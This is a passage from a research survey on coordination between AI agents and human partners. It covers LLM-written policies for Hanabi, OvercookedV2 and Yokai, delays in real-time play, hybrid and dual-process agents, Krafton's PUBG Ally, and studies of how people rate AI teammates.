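Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write a complete strategy as code, in a single attempt. These programs often relied on some ordering of the words. Some matched "cat" with "on" because each word came first in its list. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, and matched "cat" with "off". Each rule seems sensible on its own, but programs that use different rules guess wrong every time when paired.

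One remedy was a short instruction in the prompt to reject any strategy that depends on an arbitrary signal or an arbitrary division of roles. All designers could agree on this instruction in advance, much as they might agree on a learning method. With it, models choosing their own moves consistently showed the pet, and GPT-5.2 failed less often in five of the nine problems. The instruction had less effect on the programs that models wrote. It also made models too cautious in problems where players need to build a convention during the game, because the models kept returning to the safe option.

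### Programs refined by self-play

Chirra and colleagues returned to written programs with newer models and gave them a chance to test and revise their work. They used coding agents, which are language models connected to software for editing files and running code. Each run works as follows:

1. The agent starts in a fresh workspace. The files describe the game's rules, each player's observations and actions, and the reward. They also include a template for the policy and code for running test games. The agent cannot see the simulator's source code or use the internet.
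2. The instructions ask for a policy that scores well with partners from independent runs. The researchers word them differently each time, so that identical prompts cannot produce a shared habit.
3. The agent writes a policy, tests it with a copy of itself and revises it. In a log, it records the idea behind each change, the result, and why it kept or rejected the change.
4. After at most two hours, the agent leaves the policy it considers best for an unfamiliar partner. The program then plays without any further help from the language model, which also avoids the delay of consulting it at every move.

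Each model completed six runs per game. The researchers then paired the programs from different runs and played 1,024 games per pairing.

The agent never sees a cross-play score while it works, so it has to judge which choices a stranger could follow. Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, sometimes wrote its own test partners to stand in for strangers. In one OvercookedV2 layout, its policy signalled a recipe by placing markers on two counters, and some of the test partners could not read the signal. The agent changed the policy to try another signal whenever the pot stayed empty or the partner added the wrong ingredient. It then tested the policy with partners that moved at half speed, to make sure that it would not treat a slow partner as one that had misread the signal.

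The instructions affected the results. When Chirra and colleagues asked only for the highest self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with copies of themselves but had a larger gap between their self-play and cross-play scores.

### Scores in OvercookedV2 and Yokai

The table gives cross-play scores. The first column of scores shows the best result among the earlier methods that Chirra and colleagues included. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are OpenAI models, and the other two are from Anthropic.

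| Game | Best earlier method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demo Cook, Simple | 112 | 174 | 197 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, Wide | 62 | 162 | 193 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination, Simple | 46 | 129 | 130 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, Ring | 83 | 133 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol, Simple | 7 | 155 | 168 | 155 | 172 |
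| Test-Time Protocol, Wide | 23 | 202 | 120 | 177 | 218 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, perfect memory | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Yokai, 16 cards, perfect memory | 0.0 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The comparison leaves out MATE, the method that shares attention maps, but its score of 132 in Demo Cook Simple is still well below those of all four models. In the Grounded Coordination layouts, the programs press the button that displays the recipe, which slightly lowers their score. As a result, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 138 in self-play in the simple version, compared with 154 for ordinary self-play agents, but their score barely fell with partners from other runs.

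The Test-Time Protocol scores are the most surprising, because no fixed signal works with every partner in those layouts. The programs adapt to their partners even though their code stays the same. One of GPT-6 Astra's programs places a marker, records which ingredient the cook then puts in the pot, and reuses signals that produced the right soup. When it is the cook, it treats a change of signal after cooking has started as a correction. A program by Claude Fable 5.1 weighs 17 possible explanations of its partner's behaviour, including that the partner is not signalling at all.

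Pairs of programs written by different models also outscored the best earlier cross-play result in every OvercookedV2 and Yokai setting that Chirra and colleagues tested. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the strongest pair. Some pairs still scored clearly lower than their programs did when paired with copies of themselves. Programs by less capable models fell much further behind, with those by GPT-5.6 Luna averaging only 8 and 4 in the two Test-Time Protocol layouts.

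*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) had introduced Yōkai as a benchmark because cross-play in Hanabi was already nearly perfect. In the nine-card game with imperfect memory, the two best models scored above the human pairs' average of 5.7. The comparison is not quite fair, because a program can store every card it has seen, while people forget.

### Conventions supplied as text

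In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues ran each model in two conditions. In the standard condition, the agent received only the rules. In the other, it also received the Level 1 documentation of the H-group conventions, with worked examples, and was told that its partners would follow them. They tested the programs with the human proxies and with Will-Hanabi, the Hanabi community's hand-written bot, which follows Level 1 and averages 21.05 points when paired with a copy of itself. Lost games counted as zero.

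| Policy | Self-play | Cross-play | With human proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.93 | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
| – with conventions | 18.59 | 18.26 | 16.92 | 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.00 | 19.35 | 18.60 | 12.38 |
| – with conventions | 20.05 | 19.09 | 17.75 | 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
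| – with conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| – with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid, from GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid, from Claude Fable 5.1 | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The documentation raised Claude Fable 5.1's score with Will-Hanabi from 14.87 to 20.25. That is close to the bot's score when it plays with itself and far above off-belief learning's score of 5.19.

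The same text made no clear difference with the human proxies. Two models scored slightly higher with it and two slightly lower, mostly within the margin of error. The proxies learned from people who mix basic and advanced conventions, so a program that sticks to Level 1 may misinterpret some of their moves. The text lowered the scores of weaker models, which apparently could not turn it into working code. GPT-5.6 Luna's average self-play score fell from 13.82 to 1.54.

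In three-player games, Chirra and colleagues also looked for the finesse, in which a hint to one player prompts another to play a card that no hint has pointed to. GPT-6 Astra's programs almost never gave the required hint without the documentation, but with it they gave the hint in 43% of the available cases, and the other two players completed the sequence in 32%. Will-Hanabi's figures were 57% and 48%. The opportunity came up in about 0.4% of turns, so the finesse hardly affects the score, but it is a demanding test of whether a program can apply a convention.

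### The hybrid method

Even the best programs scored two to three points less than trained networks in self-play. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that updates beliefs about hidden cards over a long game. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from turn to turn, can learn this over billions of steps of self-play, but nobody can simply hand it a page of conventions. The researchers combined the two by training a network with the loss

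L(θ) = L_SP(θ) + λ · L_CE(θ), where L_CE(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(a_code | τ) ].

L_SP is the ordinary self-play loss. The second term keeps the network close to the written program, much as the earlier penalty kept the human proxies close to a clone. In this term, a_code is the move that the program would make after history τ. The term is about 0.11 if the network gives that move a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. The researchers set λ to 0.2. The hybrid needs only a written description of the conventions, whereas the proxies needed a large collection of recorded games.

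The hybrids matched the strongest trained agents in self-play and cross-play, and scored highest with both kinds of bot. The version based on GPT-6 Astra averaged 21.75 with the human proxies, compared with 17.87 for the programs alone. This suggests that the programs had lost more points to weak card tracking than to wrong conventions. The hybrids also scored higher with Will-Hanabi than Will-Hanabi does with itself. But they did not beat the plain programs at every team size. With five players, Astra's programs averaged 20.91 with Will-Hanabi and its hybrids 20.03.

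### What the models already knew

A language model may have read about these benchmarks before being tested on them. Chirra and colleagues checked for this by questioning the models and having another model grade the answers. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six OvercookedV2 layouts or describe what made them difficult. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six, though none of the models could draw a layout exactly. Fable scored 0.66 out of 1 on these questions and Astra 0.10, yet their programs did about equally well. If the programs' high scores came mainly from remembered solutions, we would expect Fable's programs to do much better than Astra's.

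The researchers also designed two new layouts, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook. In cross-play on these layouts, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 66 and 77 points, and Claude Fable 5.1's averaged 64 and 75. Agents trained with IPPO averaged 31 and 36, although they had scored 90 and 80 with their training partners. No model can have memorised the new layouts, but the rules of OvercookedV2 had not changed.

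In Hanabi, the models' prior knowledge clearly affects the results. The models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling Level 1 conventions, but only 42% to 75% on worked examples. One program that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote in the standard condition uses the H-group's term "chop". The score of 14.87 points with Will-Hanabi therefore already reflects some knowledge of the conventions. The rise to 20.25 measures the benefit of having the text at hand and knowing that the partner follows it.

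Shared background knowledge is also a reason to be careful with the cross-play scores. Models from different companies were trained on much of the same human writing, so their programs are less independent than they look. Chirra and colleagues reply that people also rely on a common understanding of what actions mean when they work with strangers. This is a fair defence if the aim is to cooperate with people, but the shared knowledge still makes the comparison with networks trained from scratch somewhat uneven.

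### Older models and missing people

Better models explain much of the difference between these results and the failures that Hayler and colleagues reported. Even when GPT-6 Astra wrote its programs in a single attempt, as in the earlier study, they beat the strongest trained agents in cross-play in all of the ten settings except Hanabi. Revision also raised the cross-play average in 25 of 30 comparisons across three models.

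However, newer models are not always better at choosing moves themselves. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed the pet far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Yet in a single attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote programs that averaged 130 in cross-play in Grounded Coordination Simple, the layout based on the cat–dog game. Writing a strategy for both seats may help a model notice that a signal is arbitrary. The two tests differ in too many other ways to settle this, and Chirra and colleagues did not try their coding agents on the nine small problems.

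No person has yet played with these programs in a published trial, and Chirra and colleagues warn against reading their scores as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people. The results with the human proxies and Will-Hanabi are encouraging for partners who know the H-group conventions, but they give little evidence about how the programs would play with anyone else. The OvercookedV2 comparison doesn't include even a human proxy, so it is unknown how the programs would respond to a cook who leaves the task, changes plans or clutters the counters with plates.

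## Acting in real time with a human partner

A program that a language model wrote in advance can respond at once, but a model that chooses each move itself may need several seconds per move. This delay does no harm in Hanabi, which is turn-based. In Overcooked, the other cook keeps moving and the soup keeps cooking while the model decides. In some versions, dishes also burn and orders expire.

If a decision takes L seconds and a timestep lasts d seconds, the game advances about L/d steps before the cook acts. With quarter-second steps, a two-second decision takes effect eight steps late. By then the partner may have picked up the dish that the cook is about to fetch. The cook is responding to the kitchen as it was eight steps ago, so delay introduces hidden information into a game that officially has none. A cook who stops to think in a narrow corridor also blocks it.

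Players also have little time to explain their plans or infer a partner's. Saying "I'll get the dish" can take as long as getting it. In the earlier example, two steps towards the dishes made the partner's goal almost certain, but at this pace two steps take half a second, and a cook who needs two seconds to act on that inference will often be too late.

In Hanabi, a delay can be informative. A player who hesitates before an ordinary discard has probably considered another move, and a partner may suspect that a hint given after a long pause is an unusual one. In the formal model described earlier, a player's history records what they have seen and done but not how long each move took, so a program built on it can't distinguish a hesitant partner from a confident one.

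### The same policy at two speeds

A program can also be too fast for its partner. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, tested the same self-play policy for Overcooked at two speeds. In their first study, it acted once per frame. In the second, they spaced its actions at intervals sampled from games between people.

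The researchers recruited 436 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded those who had missing data or had not done the basic cooking tasks. This left 91 people who played with the full-speed program, 85 who played with the slowed one, and 62 pairs of people. Participants played 20 rounds and earned $3 plus 20 cents for each soup their team delivered.

To compare the teams, Roessling and colleagues used a complementarity ratio,

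p̂ = X_HC / max(X_H, X_C),

where X_HC is the average number of soups delivered by a person and a program together, X_H is the average for two people, and X_C is the average for two copies of the program. A ratio of 1 means that mixed teams match the better of the two uniform teams.

| | Program at full speed | Program at human speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complementarity ratio | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Balance of work within mixed teams (higher is more even) | 1.27 | 1.39 |
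| Division of labour | People did more of every task | The program did more with onions, people more plating and delivery |

Mixed teams did worse than human pairs and program pairs at both speeds. At human speed, the differences were only just significant (p = 0.04 against human pairs and p = 0.03 against program pairs).

The rise from 0.13 to 0.75 does not show that mixed teams delivered more soups, because the two ratios have different denominators. Slowing the program also slowed the teams of two programs, which then did no better than human pairs. If this cut the best uniform team's output by a factor of about 5.8, the ratio would rise from 0.13 to 0.75 even if mixed teams delivered as many soups as before. Roessling and colleagues conclude that matching the speeds did not improve overall team performance.

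The change in how teams divided the work is better evidence that speed matters. With the full-speed program, people did more of everything, though the difference was smallest for putting onions in the pot. With the slowed program, the two players specialised, and they split the work more evenly (p < 0.001).

The researchers point out that the policy had trained only with partners that acted as often as it did. When it ran at full speed, a person would have appeared motionless for many frames at a time, which had rarely or never happened in training. Slowing the policy made the game easier for the person to follow but also more like the policy's training, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. Roessling and colleagues suggest training policies with partners of many speeds, which would help separate the effects.

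*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) provides related evidence from simulations. It compares agents trained with four kinds of simulated partner, one of which has built-in cognitive limits. Agents trained with fictitious co-play or population-based training depended on meeting partners produced in the same way as their training partners. Agents trained with the cognitively limited partners depended on this less.

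### Running a live game over the internet

Roessling and colleagues ran their studies in CoGrid, a library for building grid games. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) describe it in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, along with Multi-User Gymnasium, a tool that turns such a game into an online experiment with instructions, a waiting room and questionnaires.

Online experiments add a delay of their own. If the game runs on a central server, each key press has to travel there and the result has to travel back. At 30 frames per second, a round trip of 100 milliseconds takes three frames. Multi-User Gymnasium can avoid this by running the game in the participant's browser. When two people play, each browser keeps its own copy of the game and handles the other player's delayed moves as follows:

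1. Apply the local player's action immediately.
2. Guess the remote player's action, normally by repeating their last known one.
3. When the real action arrives, compare it with the guess.
4. If the guess was wrong, return to the last confirmed state and replay the frames since then with the correct action.

The replay happens between displayed frames, so players see little disruption. The method works only in games where the same starting state, actions and random seed always produce the same result.

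McDonald and Gonzalez demonstrated the tools with a server-based version of Cramped Room. After exclusions, 23 people played 20 rounds with a self-play agent and 18 pairs of people played together. Human pairs improved steadily. Teams with the agent delivered about the same number of soups throughout, although the people gradually made more of the deliveries. The researchers suggest that the agent could do most of the work alone, which hid any improvement in the person's play. They present the study as a demonstration, not a definitive experiment.

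The platform does not yet support chat, so researchers can't use it to study partners who talk to each other while they cook.

### A slow model, a fast model and a script

*LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) added speech and text chat to a harder version of Overcooked with several recipes, deadlines and fires. Players make about three moves per second. A person might ask the agent to chop three tomatoes and later say "one more", and the agent must work out what the phrase refers to.

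Their Hierarchical Language Agent divides the work among three components:

- The **Slow Mind**, GPT-3.5, interprets the person's request, checks whether the agent has completed it and writes replies.
- The **Fast Mind**, a compressed 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, chooses the next task, such as chopping lettuce or serving a soup. It starts from the person's exact words and switches to the Slow Mind's interpretation when that is ready.
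- The **Executor**, a hand-written script, finds a route and makes the individual moves.

The Fast Mind's choices also pass through a filter, which picks the task a with the highest value of

log P(a | s) + α V(a | s).

P is the probability that the language model assigns to the task in situation s, and V is a hand-written estimate of how much the task contributes to the score. The weight α is small while a request is outstanding and larger once the agent has completed it. As an invented example, suppose the model assigns chopping a probability of 0.5 and serving 0.2, with V = 0 for chopping and V = 1 for serving. The agent chops, as the person asked, when α = 0.5, and serves the soup when α = 2.

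Liu and colleagues compared the full agent with two other versions, one without the Fast Mind and one without the Slow Mind. They recruited 60 volunteers, 15 for each of four kitchens. Each person practised with all three agents, then played one scored game with each.

| | Slow Mind only | Fast Mind only | Full agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds from a request to choosing a task | 4.16 | 2.30 | 1.07 |
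| Seconds per individual move | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Score in Ring | 80.9 | 92.5 | 114.4 |
| Score in Partition | 33.0 | 57.7 | 100.3 |
| Score in Bottleneck | 102.4 | 103.8 | 130.3 |
| Score in Quick | 60.8 | 71.2 | 117.2 |

At three moves per second, the slow version took about 12 moves to respond to a request, compared with three for the full agent. The Fast Mind responds more slowly when it works alone, probably because it also has to read the orders, the state of the kitchen and past requests.

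In separate tests with a simple scripted routine in the human player's seat, the slow version followed a request correctly but often overcooked the food. The fast version kept making a soup after a single request for it, even when no customer was waiting for it. In the games with volunteers, only 27% of the slow version's attempts to serve were useful, compared with 85% of the fast version's and all of the full agent's. The full agent's advantage was largest in Partition, where neither player can complete an order alone, and in Quick, which has more orders and a faster pace.

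People could pause the game to type a message, so not all of their communication happened under time pressure. The trial also had no agent that used the script and the hand-written values without a language model, so although the results show that the full agent is better than its parts, they don't show how much of its skill comes from the language models.

### Planning while the cook keeps working

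Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) included such a comparison in a one-player test in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*. The player makes burgers in a game that advances every quarter of a second and deducts points for missed orders. Language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters responded quickly but rarely did anything useful. More capable models chose better actions but often responded too late, and some scored below zero. All the models did worse than a finite-state machine, which follows fixed rules for moving from one task to the next.

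DPT-Agent therefore uses a finite-state machine to control its cook's movements while a language model runs in the background. One part of the system periodically records what the partner seems to be doing and to prefer. Another reviews the game so far and writes advice for the agent. A third turns both into short pieces of code that change the finite-state machine's rules. If the model takes ten seconds to respond, the cook follows the old rules for those ten seconds.

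DPT-Agent helped most with models that reason at length. Playing with simple scripted partners, o3-mini at its longest reasoning setting averaged −43 points and contributed nothing when it used ReAct, a standard prompting method. It averaged 55 as part of DPT-Agent. Across 17 models, the average was 12 with ReAct, 15 with Reflexion, which adds reviews of past play, and 47 with DPT-Agent.

The researchers then tested DPT-Agent with university students, 68 of whom provided valid data. Each student played two games of about two minutes with each of four agents, in random order. All four agents used GPT-4o-mini and a finite-state machine, so the test compares ways of planning.

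| Kitchen | ReAct | Reflexion | DPT-Agent without partner model | DPT-Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Counter Circuit (36 people) | 99.0 | 97.8 | 103.2 | 111.5 |
| New Asymmetric Advantages (32 people) | 115.0 | 119.7 | 152.0 | 160.6 |

Planning in the background made a large difference in the second kitchen. Modeling the partner added about eight points in each kitchen, but the averages have standard errors of five to eight points, so this evidence is weaker. With scripted partners, it added only about two points on average and lowered some models' scores.

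The students did not play with the finite-state machine on its own. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DPT-Agent does not consistently outperform the machine alone across models, because powerful models still respond slowly and weaker ones often write faulty rules. A fast controller keeps an agent useful while the model generates a plan, but the plan can still be out of date by the time it is ready.

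AgileThinker, the agent in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), tries to use a plan before it is finished. One process, the planner, reasons over many timesteps, while another must choose an action at every step and can consult what the planner has written so far. Giving the second process more time lets it adapt better to the current situation, but leaves it with less of the planner's reasoning to consult.

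Newer benchmarks count thinking time as part of the task. *GPTNT* (2026) has pairs of AI agents play Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes, in which one player defuses a bomb with help from an expert. The bomb's clock runs while the models generate text, so a long explanation uses up time even if it is correct. A second mode pauses the clock, which helps researchers distinguish a bad plan from a slow one. In the cooking simulation in *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), a simulated user continues with planned actions while an AI assistant prepares its advice. The simulation advances one step for every 1.2 seconds of delay, up to 30 steps. Neither benchmark includes a human player, so they measure the effects of delay without showing how people adjust to it.

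### PUBG Ally

The South Korean company Krafton has released an AI teammate for its shooting game PUBG: Battlegrounds. The game's Ally Duo mode opened as a public test on 17 June 2026 and was due to run for two weeks. In this mode, a person teams up with an AI character called Ella and talks to her through a microphone. They compete against other pairs of one person and one AI, TechRadar (2026) reported. Ella can move, collect equipment, fight and follow spoken requests.

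Like the research agents, Ally combines a fast system for immediate reactions with a slower one for judging the situation. A small language model runs on the player's own computer to avoid the delay of sending requests to a server, but it has to share the graphics chip with the game. In Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*, Krafton's AI chief, Lee Kang-wook, describes compressing the model and scheduling its work alongside the game's rendering.

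Lee says the hardest technical problem was keeping speech and action consistent. The character might say it is coming to help just as its fast system reacts to an enemy by running away. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes similar problems with speaking characters in general. Advice may arrive after the player has left the area, and if the player interrupts, the software has to cancel speech already waiting to play.

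To collect data, Krafton rented internet cafés and had more than 1,000 people play about 40,000 matches with development versions of Ally. The company first rated these versions with its own formula, a weighted sum of measurements of dialogue and action. The testers ranked them quite differently, so Krafton repeatedly adjusted the weights to match what players valued. Inven Global's account doesn't give the formula or the rankings.

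Those matches far outnumber the games in any of the Overcooked trials, but Krafton used them to improve Ally. Inven Global reports no figures on whether Ally helped people win or how it compares with a human teammate. When the public test opened, it was still unclear whether Ally would react naturally in combat and whether slow or faulty speech recognition would disrupt play. Krafton planned to use the data and feedback from that test to refine Ally.

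Sung Jun-sik, who leads Krafton's research on AI for games, said in July 2026 that players dislike bots that are too good, according to the Korean outlet iNews24 (Kwak, 2026). Krafton is therefore developing versions of Ally that range from a basic substitute for a missing player to one with human-level skill.

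## How people judge AI partners and what the score leaves out

Krafton's testers ranked versions of Ally quite differently than the company's formula did. Hanabi researchers have found a similar mismatch in controlled experiments, where people can score about equally well with two partners and still strongly prefer one.

### Two Hanabi partners with similar scores

Siu, Peña and colleagues compared two such partners in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021). One was SmartBot, the hand-written program that had crashed when Bard and colleagues paired it with learned agents. The other, an other-play agent, had the best published cross-play score at the time. The researchers expected people to score higher with the other-play agent and to prefer it, because its training prepares it for unfamiliar partners.

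The 29 participants joined by video call. After a practice game, each played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. The researchers balanced the order of the agents across participants. After every game, participants rated 12 statements from 1 to 7, including statements about trust, teamwork and whether they understood the agent's intentions. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents.

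Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709), but with so few people and a new shuffle every game, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Scores rose from the first set of three games to the second (p = 0.009), which suggests that people were still learning.

People's opinions of the two agents differed much more clearly. They favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also thought it was more reliable, played better and had a better grasp of the game. The eighth question, about mental workload, had no clear winner. Comments suggested that some people found the other-play agent undemanding because they had given up on working with it.

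Three participants did very well with the other-play agent, reaching 24 points in a game (one of them twice), but all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Over three games each, they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with the other-play agent, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

### Why the scores and the ratings came apart

Other-play prepares an agent for partners trained in the same way, which people are not. Siu and colleagues also point out that other-play does not remove every private convention. Some other-play agents use colour hints to mean "discard the fifth card", a rule that a person would need many games to discover. Until then, the agent seems to ignore what it is told. One participant said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

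The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated the other-play agent much lower than the other ten did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes much of what they know useless. The correlation between experience and score was 0.25 for SmartBot and 0.19 for the other-play agent, too close to support a real difference, although Siu and colleagues report that experience went with higher scores only for SmartBot.

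The score is a poor measure of how an AI partner behaved, because it also depends on the shuffle and on the human player, who can make up for the partner's odd moves. People's ratings of how well the team was playing correlated weakly with the score (r = 0.28), but their ratings of the agent's own play did not correlate significantly with it.

The study compared only one learned agent with one hand-written one, so it can't show that people prefer hand-written agents in general.

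### Which properties of an agent people respond to

Siu and other researchers tested eight agents with 241 people in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025). They first measured how each agent behaved and scored in games without people. They then had people play with the agents and rate them, and looked for measurements that predicted the ratings.

The final score a person and an agent achieved together only weakly predicted how much the person liked the agent. The agent's self-play and cross-play scores were weak to moderate predictors. How varied the agent's actions were and how often it made dominated moves predicted preferences better than the final score did.

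A dominated move is one that is clearly worse than another available move, such as discarding a playable card. Suppose the red stack is at 1 and a player has used two hints to tell the agent that it holds a red 2. If the agent discards that card, the final score may not change, since the team may still be able to play the other red 2. But the player has seen the agent waste both hints. The researchers let people mark moves as questionable during the game and conclude that training should also discourage moves that merely look irrational to a person.

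Contrary to common assumptions, these results show that a higher team score does not reliably make an AI partner more popular, and that how well an AI plays with other programs only roughly predicts how much people will like it. The researchers also doubt that some of the most widely used reinforcement learning techniques help when the partner is a person.

In the larger study, unlike the earlier one, people rated SmartBot and the other-play agent about equally, and agents trained with off-belief learning were among the best liked. Like the other-play agent, those agents are learned, but they start from the literal content of hints, which every player knows. The earlier study therefore probably showed that people object to partners they can't make sense of, whether or not a person wrote the partner's rules.

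Each property has only eight values, one per agent, so the correlations are less secure than 241 participants might suggest. Recruiting more people would make the ratings more precise, but a property could still easily look important because two or three popular agents happen to share it.

Scores and ratings can also agree when the difference in skill is large. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), people played with three agents while each player could see only part of the scene. The new agent, PIP, averaged 476 points, ahead of GOAT with 370 and GAMMA with 356. People also gave PIP the highest rating for coordination, 5.01, but they rated GAMMA (3.68) above GOAT (3.26) despite GOAT's slightly higher score.

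### Two questionnaires for cooperation

Researchers who develop new agents usually write their own survey questions. Zhang and colleagues, for example, asked whether the agent adapted, was consistent, seemed human, got in the way and was frustrating. When every team asks different questions, nobody can compare the answers across studies. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues therefore developed two standard questionnaires in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026). People answer both on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

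The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner. The researchers based them on joint activity theory, which lists qualities that make someone easy to work with, such as showing one's intentions, being predictable and responding to guidance. For example, people say whether they felt the agent was dependable, made its goals clear and took account of information they shared.

The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements, three each about the team, the respondent and the partner. Examples are "The agent and I were a team", "I supported the agent" and "The agent supported me". Both questionnaires have a version that replaces "the agent" with "the person", so researchers can compare AI partners with human ones.

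Attig and colleagues tested the questionnaires with 409 people in three very different settings:

- 94 students played Hanabi.
- 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot, some more helpful than others.
- 133 drivers of electric cars rated Tesla's trip planner, using only the first questionnaire because the planner is hardly a teammate.

Answers to the first questionnaire were very consistent with each other (Cronbach's α averaged 0.93, where 1 is the maximum). They also correlated with related judgements, such as how competent the partner seemed (0.74 on average). The researchers dropped a fifteenth statement, about whether the partner noticed differences in approach, because people were unsure how to answer it and it fitted poorly with the rest.

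In the Hanabi study, each student played two games with another person and two with each of two programs, Piers and Rainbow. Piers is a rule-based program derived from human play. Rainbow is a reinforcement-learning agent trained with Piers as its partner. The table gives the average ratings.

| | Human partner | Piers | Rainbow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
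| Teaming: the team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Teaming: the partner | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: oneself | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Participants' ratings of Piers came surprisingly close to their ratings of a human partner. The difference in cooperativity was small (p = 0.021), and the difference in the overall teaming score was not significant. The measured gap may even exaggerate the true one, because the researchers told participants, just before they filled in the questionnaires, whether their partner had been a person or a program. Some participants may have rated the programs lower for that reason.

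That disclosure can't explain the much larger gap between Piers and Rainbow. The answers to individual statements are more informative. People gave Piers 4.3 and Rainbow 2.6 for taking account of shared information, and 4.0 and 2.1 for being dependable. Rainbow's low ratings resemble the complaints about the other-play agent in 2021. But Rainbow is a weak example of a learned partner. Agents trained with a single partner usually play badly with anyone else, so its low ratings may mostly reflect bad play.

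People rated their own contribution about equally high with all three partners. With Rainbow, those who thought the agent was less competent tended to rate themselves higher. Attig and colleagues suspect that people like to see themselves as cooperative, and they recommend caution with this part of the questionnaire. Its three statements also had low internal consistency in Hanabi (α between 0.37 and 0.50), perhaps because the game leaves players no way to stop cooperating.

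The questionnaires measure how cooperative a partner seems. The researchers have not yet compared the answers with game scores or error rates, so it is still unknown whether teams work better when the partner seems more cooperative.

### Who uses whose work in the kitchen

Overcooked allows a more direct test of cooperation because the game records what each cook does with every onion and dish. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) used such records in *Who is Helping Whom?* to count how often one cook relied on the other's work.

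They describe each action by what must be true before it, pre(a), and what it makes true, add(a). Two actions by different players form an interdependence if

add(a_giver) ⊆ pre(a_receiver), with the giver acting first.

The first player's action creates a condition that the second player's action requires. For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The second cook couldn't pick up the onion if it weren't there.

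Passing things back and forth would also count under this definition, so the researchers add that the object must end up contributing to the goal and must not go round in a loop. The interdependence is constructive if the second cook puts the onion in the pot and the team serves the soup, but not if the second cook puts the onion back on the counter and the first picks it up again.

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot. They tested four kinds of agent in Forced Coordination, where the cooks have to cooperate, and Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional. Three were trained with methods described earlier: fictitious co-play, MEP and HSP. The fourth, COLE, also trains with a varied population of partners.

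The researchers also counted offers, such as an onion placed on the counter, and how many of them the agent never took up. The table gives averages from the games with people.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: reward | Constructive interdependencies | Human offers not taken up | Forced Coordination: reward | Constructive interdependencies | Human offers not taken up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
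| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious co-play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Counter Circuit, the agent and the person mostly made soup separately, and reward was only weakly related to cooperation (r = 0.19). COLE's teams earned the equivalent of almost four soups per game, but the cooks made constructive use of each other's work (a "constructive interdependency") only about twice. The best teams with MEP earned 80 points with about 1.3 constructive interdependencies.

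In Forced Coordination, reward and cooperation were closely related (r = 0.81), but the layout makes this almost inevitable, because each soup needs three onions and a dish, and all four have to cross the counter. Assuming the usual 20 points per soup, the averages in the table work out to almost exactly four interdependencies per soup for every agent, compared with between 0.4 and 0.9 in Counter Circuit. The count therefore adds little to the score in Forced Coordination and is useful mainly in layouts where cooperation is optional.

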